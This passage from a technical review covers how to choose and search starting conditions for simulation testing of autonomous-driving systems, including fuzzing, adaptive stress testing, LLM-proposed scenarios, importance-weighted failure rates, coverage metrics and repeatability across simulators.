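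Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chooses starts one at a time and places each new one in relation to those already tried. The method grows a rapidly-exploring random tree, which comes from robot path planning. Each point in the tree is one arrangement of vehicles:

1. Draw a random arrangement.
2. Find the arrangement in the tree that is closest to it.
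3. Move a fixed distance from that arrangement towards the random one.
4. Add the result to the tree and start an episode from it.

If the tree contains only highway-v0's usual positions for the nearest car, 18 to 24 m ahead, and step 1 draws positions between 0 and 100 m, about 76% of the draws lie beyond 24 m. The closest point in the tree to all of these is the one at 24 m. If the tree grows by 2 m at a time, any of these draws puts the next start at 26 m, inside the empty range that the audit of highway-v0 found. The tree spreads outwards because the points at its edge are the closest to everything beyond it.

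Kusari also chooses some starts by slightly changing the highest-scoring start so far. The first episode always uses the tree. The probability of using it then falls by 0.2% per episode, reaching one half after about 350 episodes.

The purpose was training, and a high score means the policy drove well. A tester looking for failures should reverse the second rule and make small changes to the lowest-scoring starts.

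Over 50 runs of 1,000 episodes with each method on Cartpole, a simple balancing task, coverage was 19.5% higher and reward 42.3% higher with the tree than without it. For highway-env, Kusari shows one run with the tree and one without. Coverage and reward were again higher with the tree, but Kusari reports no count of crashes, so the experiment doesn't show that the method finds more failures.

The coverage figure is also hard to interpret. Kusari compresses the recorded states to two dimensions, lays a grid over them and reports the share of occupied cells. Kusari recomputes the compression for each batch of episodes, so the same cell can represent different traffic in different batches. Kusari calls the figure a pseudo-measure, for which higher is better but 100% doesn't mean complete coverage.

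In highway-env, the tree varies the vehicles' positions along and across the road but not their speeds or headings. A full highway-v0 scene has 51 vehicles and therefore 102 position coordinates, far too many for a tree to cover. A tester would do better to vary only the positions and speeds of the nearest two or three cars.

### Fuzzing from seed scenarios

DriveFuzz, one of the five fuzzers in Yang and colleagues' comparison, builds up a scenario around each seed, which consists of a map and a start and a destination for the ego vehicle. Kim and colleagues describe the following loop:

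1. Add a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery patch to the scenario.
2. Make several altered versions of the scenario, and run each one.
3. If the ego vehicle crashes, breaks a traffic rule or gets stuck, save the scenario and go to the next seed.
4. Otherwise, score how well the ego vehicle drove in each version, keep the version with the lowest score and return to step 1.
5. Give up on the seed after a set number of rounds.

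The score is

$$\text{score} = -\left(n_{\text{acc}} + n_{\text{brake}} + n_{\text{turn}} + n_{\text{over}} + n_{\text{under}} + \frac{c}{d_{\min}}\right)$$

where the five counts are the simulator frames with hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turning, oversteer and understeer, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance to another road user in metres, and $c$ is a weight that the tester sets. Hard braking means more than 0.6 times the acceleration due to gravity.

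DriveFuzz varies both the starting conditions and what happens afterwards. It places each new road user at a random position near the ego vehicle's start, and can later change that road user's position, speed and path. It also changes the weather. If a new position overlaps another object, DriveFuzz draws another one. This happens 300 times per run on average and takes almost no time compared with the simulation.

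Kim and colleagues tested Autoware and Behavior Agent, a driving program that comes with CARLA. They used 40 seeds and ran four simulators in parallel for a week, enough time for about 16,000 runs at the average rate. They found 34 faults: 18 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and 3 in CARLA itself. In one, Autoware detects a car that cuts in from the side but doesn't brake for it. In another, Behavior Agent plans a bad route when the ego vehicle starts inside a junction.

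In six-hour runs on Autoware, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without it, over three runs each from the same seed. But all 19 came from three faults, and the seed had already exposed one of them. The experiment shows that the score helps DriveFuzz find failures faster, but not that it helps find more kinds of fault.

The comparison with an older tool, AV-Fuzzer, is less direct. Kim and colleagues concluded from its source code that it could not find 26 of the 34 faults, but they didn't run it on the same systems for the same time. AV-Fuzzer always starts two other vehicles at the same positions and varies only their speeds and manoeuvres. Some of the 26 faults involve no other vehicle, so changing those starting positions would not be enough to expose them.

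A fuzzer can miss failures that its score doesn't steer it towards. If $c$ is 1 and the simulator runs at 20 frames a second, one second of hard braking lowers the score by 20, while passing a pedestrian at 0.5 m lowers it by only 2. The search then moves towards rough driving, and a car that drives smoothly but passes very close to a pedestrian looks safe by its score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle around one type of failure and miss others.

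DriveFuzz also limits its own search by starting road users at least a few metres apart and capping the other vehicles at a low speed. Kim and colleagues give 20 mph (about 9 m/s) as an example. With that cap, even a very long search will not produce a car approaching from behind at 25 m/s. Testers should therefore audit a fuzzer's ranges as they would a simulator's defaults.

### Adaptive stress testing

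Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. It treats the search as a decision problem in which a program, the solver, controls everything uncertain around the ego vehicle. At each time step, the solver chooses, for example, how a pedestrian accelerates and how large the sensor errors are. The driving system reacts, and the solver receives a reward.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their reward was

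$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{when there is a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{when time runs out without one} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and $M$ measures how unusual the solver's choice was. If a pedestrian's acceleration normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², then an acceleration of 0.3 m/s² by itself gives $M = 3$. The large penalty makes any collision better for the solver than none. Among collisions, the solver earns more from those that need less unusual behaviour.

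The system under test was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that stops for pedestrians, but only once they are in the road. Koren and colleagues compared two solvers. Monte Carlo tree search tries out sequences of choices and spends more time on promising ones, while deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make the choices. Each search began from one of three fixed starts:

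| Pedestrians at the start, measured from the centre of the car's lane | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m away | 491 million | 0.8 million | Pedestrian |
| One, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | Car |
| Two, 2 m and 5 m away on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | Pedestrian |

From all three starts, the neural network found collisions that were more likely than those the tree search found. Its speed advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, because the tree-search figures are for 100 searches. A single tree search from the second start took about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the network needed.

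The last column is the most useful one for choosing starts. When the pedestrian started 2 m away, they were almost in the road, and the solver had to turn them towards the car to cause a collision. When they started 4 m away, they only had to keep walking, because the car did not react to them until they stepped off the kerb. The search from 4 m therefore exposed a real fault in the driving model that the search from 2 m had not shown.

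Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is a useful upper limit, since every other failure is at most as likely. The limit applies only to single runs, so a thousand different failures could each be slightly less likely and together be much more common. It also holds only if the solver has found the true maximum, and Koren et al. warn that the solver can settle on a local one. The method also needs accurate models of all the road users, because those models determine which behaviour counts as likely.

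### One solver for a continuous range of starts

The neural-network solver handled only one starting condition at a time. Covering every combination of five starting variables would require training 32 separate solvers with two values per variable, 243 with three, and 100,000 with ten.

In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) replaced these with a single recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the start state and its previous choice. The simulation contains no other randomness, so the start state and past choices determine the current situation, and the network doesn't need the simulator's internal data.

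Each training run begins with a start drawn evenly from these ranges:

| Variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian's position along the road | −1 to 1 m from the middle of the crossing |
| Pedestrian's distance from the edge of the road | 2 to 6 m |
| Car's distance from the crossing | 26.25 to 43.75 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0 to 2 m/s |
| Car's speed | 8.34 to 13.96 m/s |

To compare the solvers, Koren and Kochenderfer divided this space into 32 boxes and ran each solver from the centre of every box. The new network found collisions in 25 boxes, compared with 21 for tree search, 29 for the older network and 30 for recurrent networks trained separately for each centre. When they instead ran the new network from several sampled starts in every box and kept the best result, it found collisions in all 32. This isn't a fair comparison with the other methods, because the new network had more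 chances to find a collision.

The new network settled after about 100 rounds of training, while the set of 32 separate solvers was still improving after 500. The collisions it found from the box centres also needed less unusual behaviour, on average, than those the solvers found. The most likely collision began away from any centre, so a grid of 32 starts would have missed it.

This method draws starting conditions at random from a range and searches only over what the pedestrian and the sensors do next, so it doesn't search for the worst starts. A dangerous start that makes up one in 100,000 of the range will rarely appear in training, and the network may handle it badly.

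The reward also ignores how likely the start is. This makes no difference when every start is equally likely, but on real roads some starts are much rarer than others. To find the most likely failure overall, a tester should compare

$$\log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $p(s_0)$ is the probability of the start and $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ that of the solver's choice at step $t$. Without the first term, a failure that needs an extremely rare start but ordinary behaviour afterwards would rank too high.

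### Unavoidable crashes and repeated failures

A search rewarded for any collision will often find ones that no driver could prevent, such as a pedestrian running into the side of a stopped car, because these tend to be the easiest to cause. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changed the reward to exclude them.

They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that define a safe distance and the proper response when the distance becomes too short. Their new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a chosen share of the run. They trained one solver with the ordinary reward and another with the new reward, on a crossing with a single pedestrian, and drew 1,000 runs from each. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of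 collision. With the new reward, the car broke the rules for more than a quarter of the time in most collisions. In one example, sensor noise led the car to drive straight into a pedestrian without stopping.

For runs without a qualifying failure, the published reward formula gives a larger penalty the more the car misbehaves, but the explanation implies the opposite. A tester who copies the formula should check the sign of this penalty.

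Under the rules, blame depends on how the car drove, not on whether the crash was avoidable. If a run starts with the car travelling at 25 m/s, 20 m from a stationary car, no braking can prevent a crash. A system that doesn't brake is still blamed for it, while one that brakes fully is not. Each start therefore still needs the avoidability check from the previous section before the search begins.

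The second common fault is finding the same failure repeatedly. Once a solver or fuzzer has found a reliable way to cause a crash, small variations on it keep earning a high reward. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict test results and save simulator runs. Combined with a genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, a driving task, it found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33 of them were exact copies of earlier ones. That left 3.8 new failures, compared with 12.2 when it ranked the candidate tests instead. A less accurate model helped the genetic algorithm find more kinds of failure, because the model's errors moved the search away from failures it had already found.

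To keep the search from repeating similar failures, Corso and colleagues added a reward for difference. Their method compares two runs by dividing each path into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the middles of corresponding segments. A new failure gets a larger reward if its path is far from those of the failures already found.

They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. The starts were fixed, with the first car 20 m from the crossing and the second 17 m behind it. Each search returned 25 failures after the same number of iterations:

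| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The new reward exposed two weaknesses in the driving model that the ordinary search had missed. But the pedestrian was still at fault in 15 of the 25 failures, because the search was rewarded for difference regardless of blame. Corso and colleagues tested their two changes separately and left combining them to later work.

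### Keeping several kinds of crash alive

Evolutionary searches can also preserve variety without changing the score. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of scenarios, selects those with high scores, combines pairs of them and makes random changes. After many generations, most of the population usually resembles the best scenario. Speciation prevents this by dividing the population into groups and carrying the best member of each group into the next generation.

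The groups depend on what counts as similar. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures of similarity. One uses the scenarios' input values. The other uses two angles measured when the vehicles are closest: the difference between their headings, and the direction of the other car as seen from the ego vehicle. These angles distinguish head-on crashes from rear-end ones, and front impacts from side impacts.

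The version based on angles works as follows:

1. Run all the scenarios and score each one. A miss scores minus the smallest distance, and a collision scores half the impact speed.
2. Go through the scenarios from the highest score down. Start a new group whenever one differs enough from the best members of all existing groups.
3. Combine and change scenarios to make the next generation.
4. Put the best member of each old group back in, replacing a weaker member of the same group if there is one.

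If only one of the two angles differs, a difference of about 24 degrees is enough for a new group.

Javanmardi and colleagues varied three inputs: when each of the two cars enters the scene, and the other car's speed, up to 30 m/s. They ran each version 10 times, simulating 500 scenarios in each of 60 generations, or about 30,000 per run. In the intersection run they show in detail, grouping by angles produced four kinds of crash, while grouping by inputs produced six scenarios of only two kinds. On a roundabout, grouping by angles produced three kinds and grouping by inputs produced two. Grouping by angles also gave more variety on average over the 10 runs in both places.

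The duplicates arise partly from the choice of inputs. Both cars follow fixed paths at constant speed, so delaying both entry times by four seconds gives the same encounter four seconds later. The version based on inputs can put these encounters in different groups. A tester can reduce such duplicates by describing each start by relative quantities, such as the difference in arrival times.

The experiment tests only the search, because it includes no driving system. The ego vehicle follows its path at 5 m/s and never brakes, so the four kinds of crash don't reveal software faults. The score also rises with impact speed, which pushes the search towards starting conditions with a very fast other car. If a real driving system were tested this way, many of the resulting crashes could be unavoidable unless the tester filtered the starting conditions.

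### Language models that propose starts

A large language model can suggest a dangerous starting condition from general knowledge about traffic, before the search has gathered any data on the system under test. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLMTester, a tool built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

LLMTester picks a start from a database and puts it in a prompt with a description of the simulator, the limits on each value and some simple advice. The language model has to analyse the situation, predict how it will develop and output an altered start. The tool runs that start, then uses the result to update the database and the next prompt. The prompts also include bad examples from earlier attempts: starts that turned out easier than the original, starts that changed too much, and starts that broke the limits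 or that even an ideal driver couldn't survive. The last kind discourages the model from producing unavoidable crashes, if the tester can recognise them.

Xu and colleagues tested two driving policies in CARLA, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitating an expert. Each method had 2,000 tests per policy. The baseline was MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that alters starts at random:

| Policy | Failures, MDPFuzz | Failures, LLMTester | Distinct failing starts, MDPFuzz | Distinct failing starts, LLMTester |
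|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 80 | 297 | 34 | 164 |
| Imitation | 129 | 198 | 44 | 96 |

LLMTester found more failures and spread them over more starts, so it wasn't only repeating one success. But MDPFuzz may be a weak baseline. In a separate test on aircraft collision avoidance, MDPFuzz found fewer failures than purely random starts did. Xu and colleagues ran no random baseline in CARLA. The table also counts starts, not underlying faults, so it doesn't show whether the extra failures have different causes.

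The language model's main weakness was that it changed numbers in coarse steps. When asked to change a value of 1.5, it tended to return 1 or 2, not 1.7. Steps that large could easily skip over a 66 cm window like the one in Autoware. Xu and colleagues therefore use the language model only for starts that are far from failing. If the policy has already done badly from a start, LLMTester makes a small random change to that start instead. In three tests outside driving, this combination found more failures than the language model alone, with 5% to 56% fewer calls to the language model.

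GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models, so these results may understate what the approach can do. Each call still takes seconds, which adds little to a 150-second run in CARLA but would slow a test in highway-env considerably.

### Searching the start and the behaviour together

Several of these methods never search the start at all, even though their results may look like a search of the whole space:

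| Method | Start state | What follows the start |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified and pairwise sampling | Planned in advance | Only if the tester adds it as a variable |
| Kusari's tree | Searched, vehicle positions only | Not searched |
| DriveFuzz | Searched, except for the ego vehicle's start, which comes from the seed | Searched |
| AV-Fuzzer | Fixed | Searched |
| Adaptive stress testing, original version and Corso and colleagues' version | Fixed | Searched |
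| Adaptive stress testing with a recurrent network | Drawn at random | Searched |
| Speciation, as Javanmardi and colleagues used it | Searched, entry times and one speed | Not searched |
| LLMTester | Searched | Not searched |

If a method uses fixed starting conditions, the tester has to supply a varied set of them, or the search will have the same gaps as the simulator's defaults. Searching over starting conditions can also improve a method that already searches behaviour. *Dynasto* (2026) used reinforcement learning to control the traffic around the ego vehicle, and found about 22% more groups of similar failures when it added a search over starting conditions.

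A raw count of failures can be misleading, because the roughly 200 different failures found for each system under test fell into only about 12 patterns. After watching the recordings, the researchers attributed the failures to unsafe driving by the ego vehicle.

Searching over starts with a genetic algorithm found slightly more groups on average than random sampling did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A tester can therefore begin with random starts from the widened distribution and keep a more complicated search only if it finds more kinds of failure in the same number of runs.

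## Reporting failure rates and coverage from a widened test

Dangerous starts make up a far larger share of a widened test than of real driving, so the test's failure rate does not estimate the failure rate on the road. Suppose a tester does 1,000 runs from dangerous starts and 1,000 from ordinary ones, and the system fails in 200 of the dangerous runs and none of the ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 10%. If only 1 real episode in 10,000 begins with a dangerous start, the rate on the road should be much lower.

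### Weighting each run by its start

Importance sampling corrects the rate by giving each run a weight:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i, \qquad w = \frac{p(s_0)}{q(s_0)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, and $f_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it didn't. The weight $w$ is the probability of the run's starting conditions occurring on the road, $p(s_0)$, divided by their probability in the test, $q(s_0)$.

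Half of the runs in the example have dangerous starts, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Each ordinary run has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.5, or almost 2. The weights of the 200 failures add up to 200 × 0.0002 = 0.04, and dividing by 2,000 runs gives 2 failures in 100,000 episodes. The raw failure rate of 10% is still useful for comparing two versions of the software from the same starts.

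When the start variables are continuous, $p$ and $q$ are probability densities, and the tester must express both in the same variables. The code for drawing avoidable starts drew the required braking uniformly between 2 and 7 m/s² and calculated the gap from it. For an ego vehicle approaching a standing car at 25 m/s, this makes gaps near 57 m about 12 times as likely as gaps near 169 m. If the tester has road data on gaps and treats the test gaps as uniformly distributed, some weights will be wrong by a large factor.

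Very large weights also make the estimate depend too heavily on single runs. If a start appears 50 times less often in the test than on the road, one failure from that start in a 10,000-run test adds 50 / 10,000, or half a percentage point, to the estimate. Keeping a good share of ordinary starts in the test prevents this.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the accuracy of $p$. If the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from 10 cases in 100,000 recorded episodes, its 95% interval is about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000. The estimated rate of 2 in 100,000 could then be from 1 to 3.7 in 100,000, and more simulation would not narrow that range.

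Testers usually can't weight failures from a fuzzer or another adaptive search in this way, because the search changes its choice of starts after every result and nobody knows $q$. They can instead mark out a region of starts around each failure, estimate how often real episodes begin there, and run new tests from starts drawn at random from the region. The share of these new runs that fail is a usable failure rate for the region.

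### What a group without failures allows

The weighted estimate of 2 in 100,000 treats the ordinary starts as if they never led to failure, but 1,000 runs are too few to show that. If the failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ independent runs is $(1-r)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

$$r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a group of $N$ runs has no failures, the underlying failure rate is at most about 3 in $N$, with 95% confidence (the 3/N rule). For 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 1,000.

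| Starts | Share of real episodes | Runs | Failures | Estimated failures per 100,000 real episodes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary | 9,999 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The test found the hidden failure and measured it well, but the system's overall failure rate could still be 150 times the estimate. The result is consistent with the system in the earlier masking example, which fails in 2.1 of every 100,000 real episodes, but also with a system that fails in 300 of every 100,000.

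Fixing the fault would barely change the upper limit. If the corrected version passed all 1,000 dangerous runs, dangerous starts would contribute at most 3 failures in 10 million real episodes, but the limit for ordinary starts would still be 3 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 2 in 100,000 would require 150,000 ordinary runs without a failure. At the 150 seconds per run that Kim and colleagues measured in CARLA, those runs would take one simulator about 260 days.

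The rule requires independent runs drawn from across the group of starts, so 10,000 resets of highway-env's single merge start don't qualify. In a fully deterministic simulator, repeating a start with the same seed and software only reproduces the first run.

### Starts that the test never draws

Weighting can't correct for starts where $q(s_0) = 0$, because the test has no runs from them to weight. Suppose no episode in the example test starts with a car closing fast from behind. If 1 real episode in 10,000 begins that way and the system fails in 30% of those episodes, the estimate of 2 failures per 100,000 episodes leaves out another 3.

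The tester can still put an upper limit on the error from the missing starts. Even if the system failed in every episode that began from one, the overall failure rate would rise by no more than those starts' share of real episodes, which here is 10 in 100,000. A report can state this limit next to the estimate when data on exposure exist.

The average weight over all runs, including those without failures, is a partial check on whether the test can produce every start that occurs on the road. If it can, the average should be close to 1. An average that settles at 0.97 means the test leaves out about 3% of real starts. Random variation would usually hide a missing share of 1 in 10,000, and the check cannot detect starts that are also missing from the data behind $p$. Some testers divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This can make the estimate steadier, but it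 rescales the average weight to 1, so the average no longer shows whether starts are missing.

A test made up only of dangerous starts has the opposite gap. In the example, it would provide no evidence about 99.99% of real episodes.

### Coverage scores and their denominators

A coverage score means little unless readers know what it is a share of. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, report covering 100% of the parameter space they defined for a test in CARLA. They divided five variables into steps: seven speeds for the ego vehicle, five for a pedestrian or cyclist, eight approach angles, nine starting distances and six times of appearance. For each variable, they calculated the share of steps that appeared in at least one run, then averaged the five shares.

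Nine runs would be enough for a perfect score, because nine is the largest number of steps for any variable. The five variables have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and the 1,024 runs in the study can have covered at most 6.8% of them. The table shows what a test of the same size would cover on average if it drew every variable independently and evenly:

| What counts as one case | Number of cases | Share covered by 1,024 random runs |
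|---|---|---|
| One value of one variable | 35 | 100% |
| A pair of values from two variables | 485 | Almost certainly 100% |
| Ego speed, distance and time of appearance | 378 | 93% |
| The same three and the approach angle | 3,024 | 29% |
| All five variables | 15,120 | 6.5% |

Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they considered critical, such as a high speed with a short time to collision. This figure is closer to what a safety tester needs, but it depends on which combinations they counted as critical.

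Both scores measure only what happens within the chosen ranges. The range for the ego vehicle's speed ends at 50 km/h, and no pedestrian or obstacle starts closer than 10 m. Narrowing the ranges would make a high score easier to reach.

The study's overall collision rate of 12.4% also reflects its mix of starting conditions. Half of the runs involved pedestrians or cyclists and had a collision rate of 17.4%, while the other half involved other vehicles and had a rate of 7.4%.

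### Graphs, behaviour and world models

Fixed variables don't suit scenes where the number of road users changes. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) describe each moment of traffic as a graph. Each road user is a node, and lines between nodes show who follows whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. They defined 18 small patterns by hand, such as a cut-in or a line of vehicles at an intersection, and used a search algorithm to find each pattern in larger scenes.

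They compared about 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities, with 2,050 scenes that they generated in CARLA:

| Pattern | Share of recorded scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |
| One vehicle simply following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

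In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, which can reveal a stopped vehicle. The CARLA scenes came from one script with randomised drivers, so another script might not have the same gaps. Mühlenstädt and Bause also looked for missing speeds within each pattern. In scenes with a vehicle ahead and another in the next lane, the CARLA set had too few neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 m/s.

These comparisons are more useful than the single score of 62% reported for both datasets together. That score seems to be the share of road users that fit at least one of the 18 patterns. If so, it measures how well the patterns describe the traffic, and adding a vague pattern would raise it. The method also can't find situations missing from both datasets, which probably include most starts just before a crash.

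Behaviour-based coverage counts what road users do during a run. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated pedestrian beside a straight 99 m road. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Pedestrians who moved at random had very high coverage of situations and actions, but with one pedestrian per test, only 3.8% of their tests were interesting. Pedestrians trained by reinforcement learning reached 16%.

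Coverage differed partly because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, which gave the more effective pedestrians less time to produce new situations. Franco-Vivo also ignored whether the car passed or failed, so we can't tell which pedestrians would expose more faults. But the experiment shows that random movement can raise a coverage score without producing many demanding tests. Proma and Alexander likewise found, in their experiment with situation coverage, that covering more situations did not expose more faults.

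A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, and some also generate the camera images. A simulator that uses one may not produce the conditions the tester requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage for these simulators with three separate counts: the conditions the tester requested, the conditions that appeared in the run, and the conditions supported by valid evidence, which excludes repeated failures and simulator errors.

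Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs from DriveArena, a simulator that generates its camera images, with UniAD and VAD as the driving systems. Only 304 runs finished. Longer runs finished less often, with UniAD completing 84 of 90 runs of 5 seconds but 58 of 90 runs of 7.5 seconds. In one group of 15 requests, UniAD never produced a driving response, so a tester who counted requests would have reported 15 tests of a system that hadn't driven. Cui and colleagues did not separately check whether the generated images matched the requested weather, so a completed run with a prompt for rain may not have tested driving in rain.

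Simulator errors can also look like dangerous events. Cui and colleagues classified 690 of 1,219 collisions and hard-braking events from another simulator as artifacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the map. When they picked 100 events for the widest coverage, 58 were artifacts or otherwise invalid and only 17 were valid failures. Their own method picked 99 valid failures and no artifacts, partly because it penalizes events with a high artifact score. In a check of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly only 41% of the time, mostly because of disagreements over duplicates, but the artifact labels all matched.

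Cui and colleagues also suggest stopping the tests when recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty in the failure rate is small. This rule is sensible for a fixed set of starts. But tests that always use the same few starts will meet the first two conditions very quickly, so the tester has to audit the starts before applying the rule.

| Measure | What the score counts | How the score can rise without a better test |
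|---|---|---|
| Chandra Shekar and Arab's index | Values tried, out of the values listed | Narrow the ranges or use wider steps |
| Mühlenstädt and Bause's graph patterns | Probably road users that fit a pattern, out of all road users | Add vaguer patterns |
| Franco-Vivo's behaviour coverage | Different situations and actions that occur | Make pedestrians move at random |
| Cui and colleagues' valid coverage | Requested conditions with valid evidence, out of all requested conditions | Request fewer or easier conditions |

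### Ranking what happens after the start

A tester may also want to report how extreme a scenario is. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, express this as a percentile. They take 0.96 seconds of recorded motorway traffic and estimate how dangerous the next 7 seconds could be in natural driving. A continuation at the 90th percentile is more dangerous than 90% of the natural continuations of that recording.

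Their measure of danger is post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle occupying a piece of road and another vehicle occupying the same piece. If $F_H$ is the cumulative distribution of this time after history $H$, a request for percentile $r$ has the target

$$t_H(r) = F_H^{-1}(1 - r)$$

The same physical value can therefore rank differently depending on the scene. A post-encroachment time of 1 second is at about the 68th percentile in scenes with three to five vehicles, but at about the 39th in scenes with nine or more, where vehicles normally pass closer together.

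A diffusion model then generates a future to match the target. The result was within 5 percentile points of the target in 1,422 of 1,440 requests. Most of this precision comes from correcting the future towards the target during generation. Without that correction, only about 25% of requests succeeded.

The percentile ranks futures, not starting conditions. The method fixes every vehicle's initial position and velocity to the recorded values, so it can't add an 8 m gap or a standing car that the recording lacks. A 90th-percentile future from a calm start may be milder than a median future from a dangerous one. Testers who use the method should therefore also report how they chose the histories and how common those histories are.

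The 90th percentile, the highest in the experiments, is far from the rarest events, since one natural future in ten is at least that dangerous. With a tolerance of 5 percentile points, the score can't distinguish a 1-in-20 future from a 1-in-1,000 one, and crashes are much rarer than either.

Liu and colleagues tested a rule-based planner in the generated traffic. It braked hard in 12.9% of the runs at the 90th percentile, compared with 3.1% in the recorded futures. Other vehicles hit it from behind in 14.6% of the 90th-percentile runs, but those vehicles repeated fixed paths and couldn't brake, so that figure isn't an estimate of a crash rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that results across evenly spaced percentiles could be combined into a failure rate for natural traffic. A tester would still have to weight the histories by their exposure.

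### Repeating the same start

A failure may not recur when the tester reruns the same start. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 128 CARLA scenarios 10 times each with the same driving system. In 40 of them (31.3%), the number of violations changed between repeats. At one junction, the ego vehicle sometimes passed safely, sometimes collided with a red car and sometimes got stuck facing it. The researchers suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions grew until the cars behaved differently.

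Some of the variation came from the measurement. In the least stable scenario, the ego vehicle drove through a street barrier on every run, but CARLA counted between zero and five collisions. The 31.3% also includes scenarios that failed on every run but with varying numbers of violations, so fewer than 40 scenarios may have switched between pass and fail.

In MetaDrive, each of 200 scenarios gave the same result in all 10 repeats once the researchers fully reset the environment before each scenario. The MetaDrive tests also used a simpler driving system, so the comparison with CARLA doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. The CARLA tests used version 0.9.10.1, and later versions may be more stable.

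Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with 10 runs each before the main test, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts 5 minutes. Even with 10 runs, a start that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing them all, and a start that passes them all could still fail in up to about a quarter of runs. Repeats are most useful for starts that have already failed or nearly failed. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester should spend most runs on new starts.

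### The same start in a second simulator

A failure that recurs on every run may still depend on the simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested one pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Each test had a car on a straight road and a pedestrian crossing from the right. The starting conditions were the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. A genetic algorithm searched for dangerous starting conditions in each simulator, and the researchers then ran the same conditions in the other.

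They called a result unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect them:

| Starts that were unsafe in | Number | Also unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared, 45 were still collisions or near misses, but the system now detected the pedestrian. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. The cause may be the simulators' models of motion, their sensors or the warning system itself. The only clear rule that held in both simulators was that the system missed the pedestrian in every dangerous start with the car at 72 km/h or faster.

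Running every test in two simulators from the start can save effort. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which a lane-keeping network would leave its lane. They used three simulators and counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in the others. On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator were valid, compared with 70% when the search ran each road in two simulators at once.

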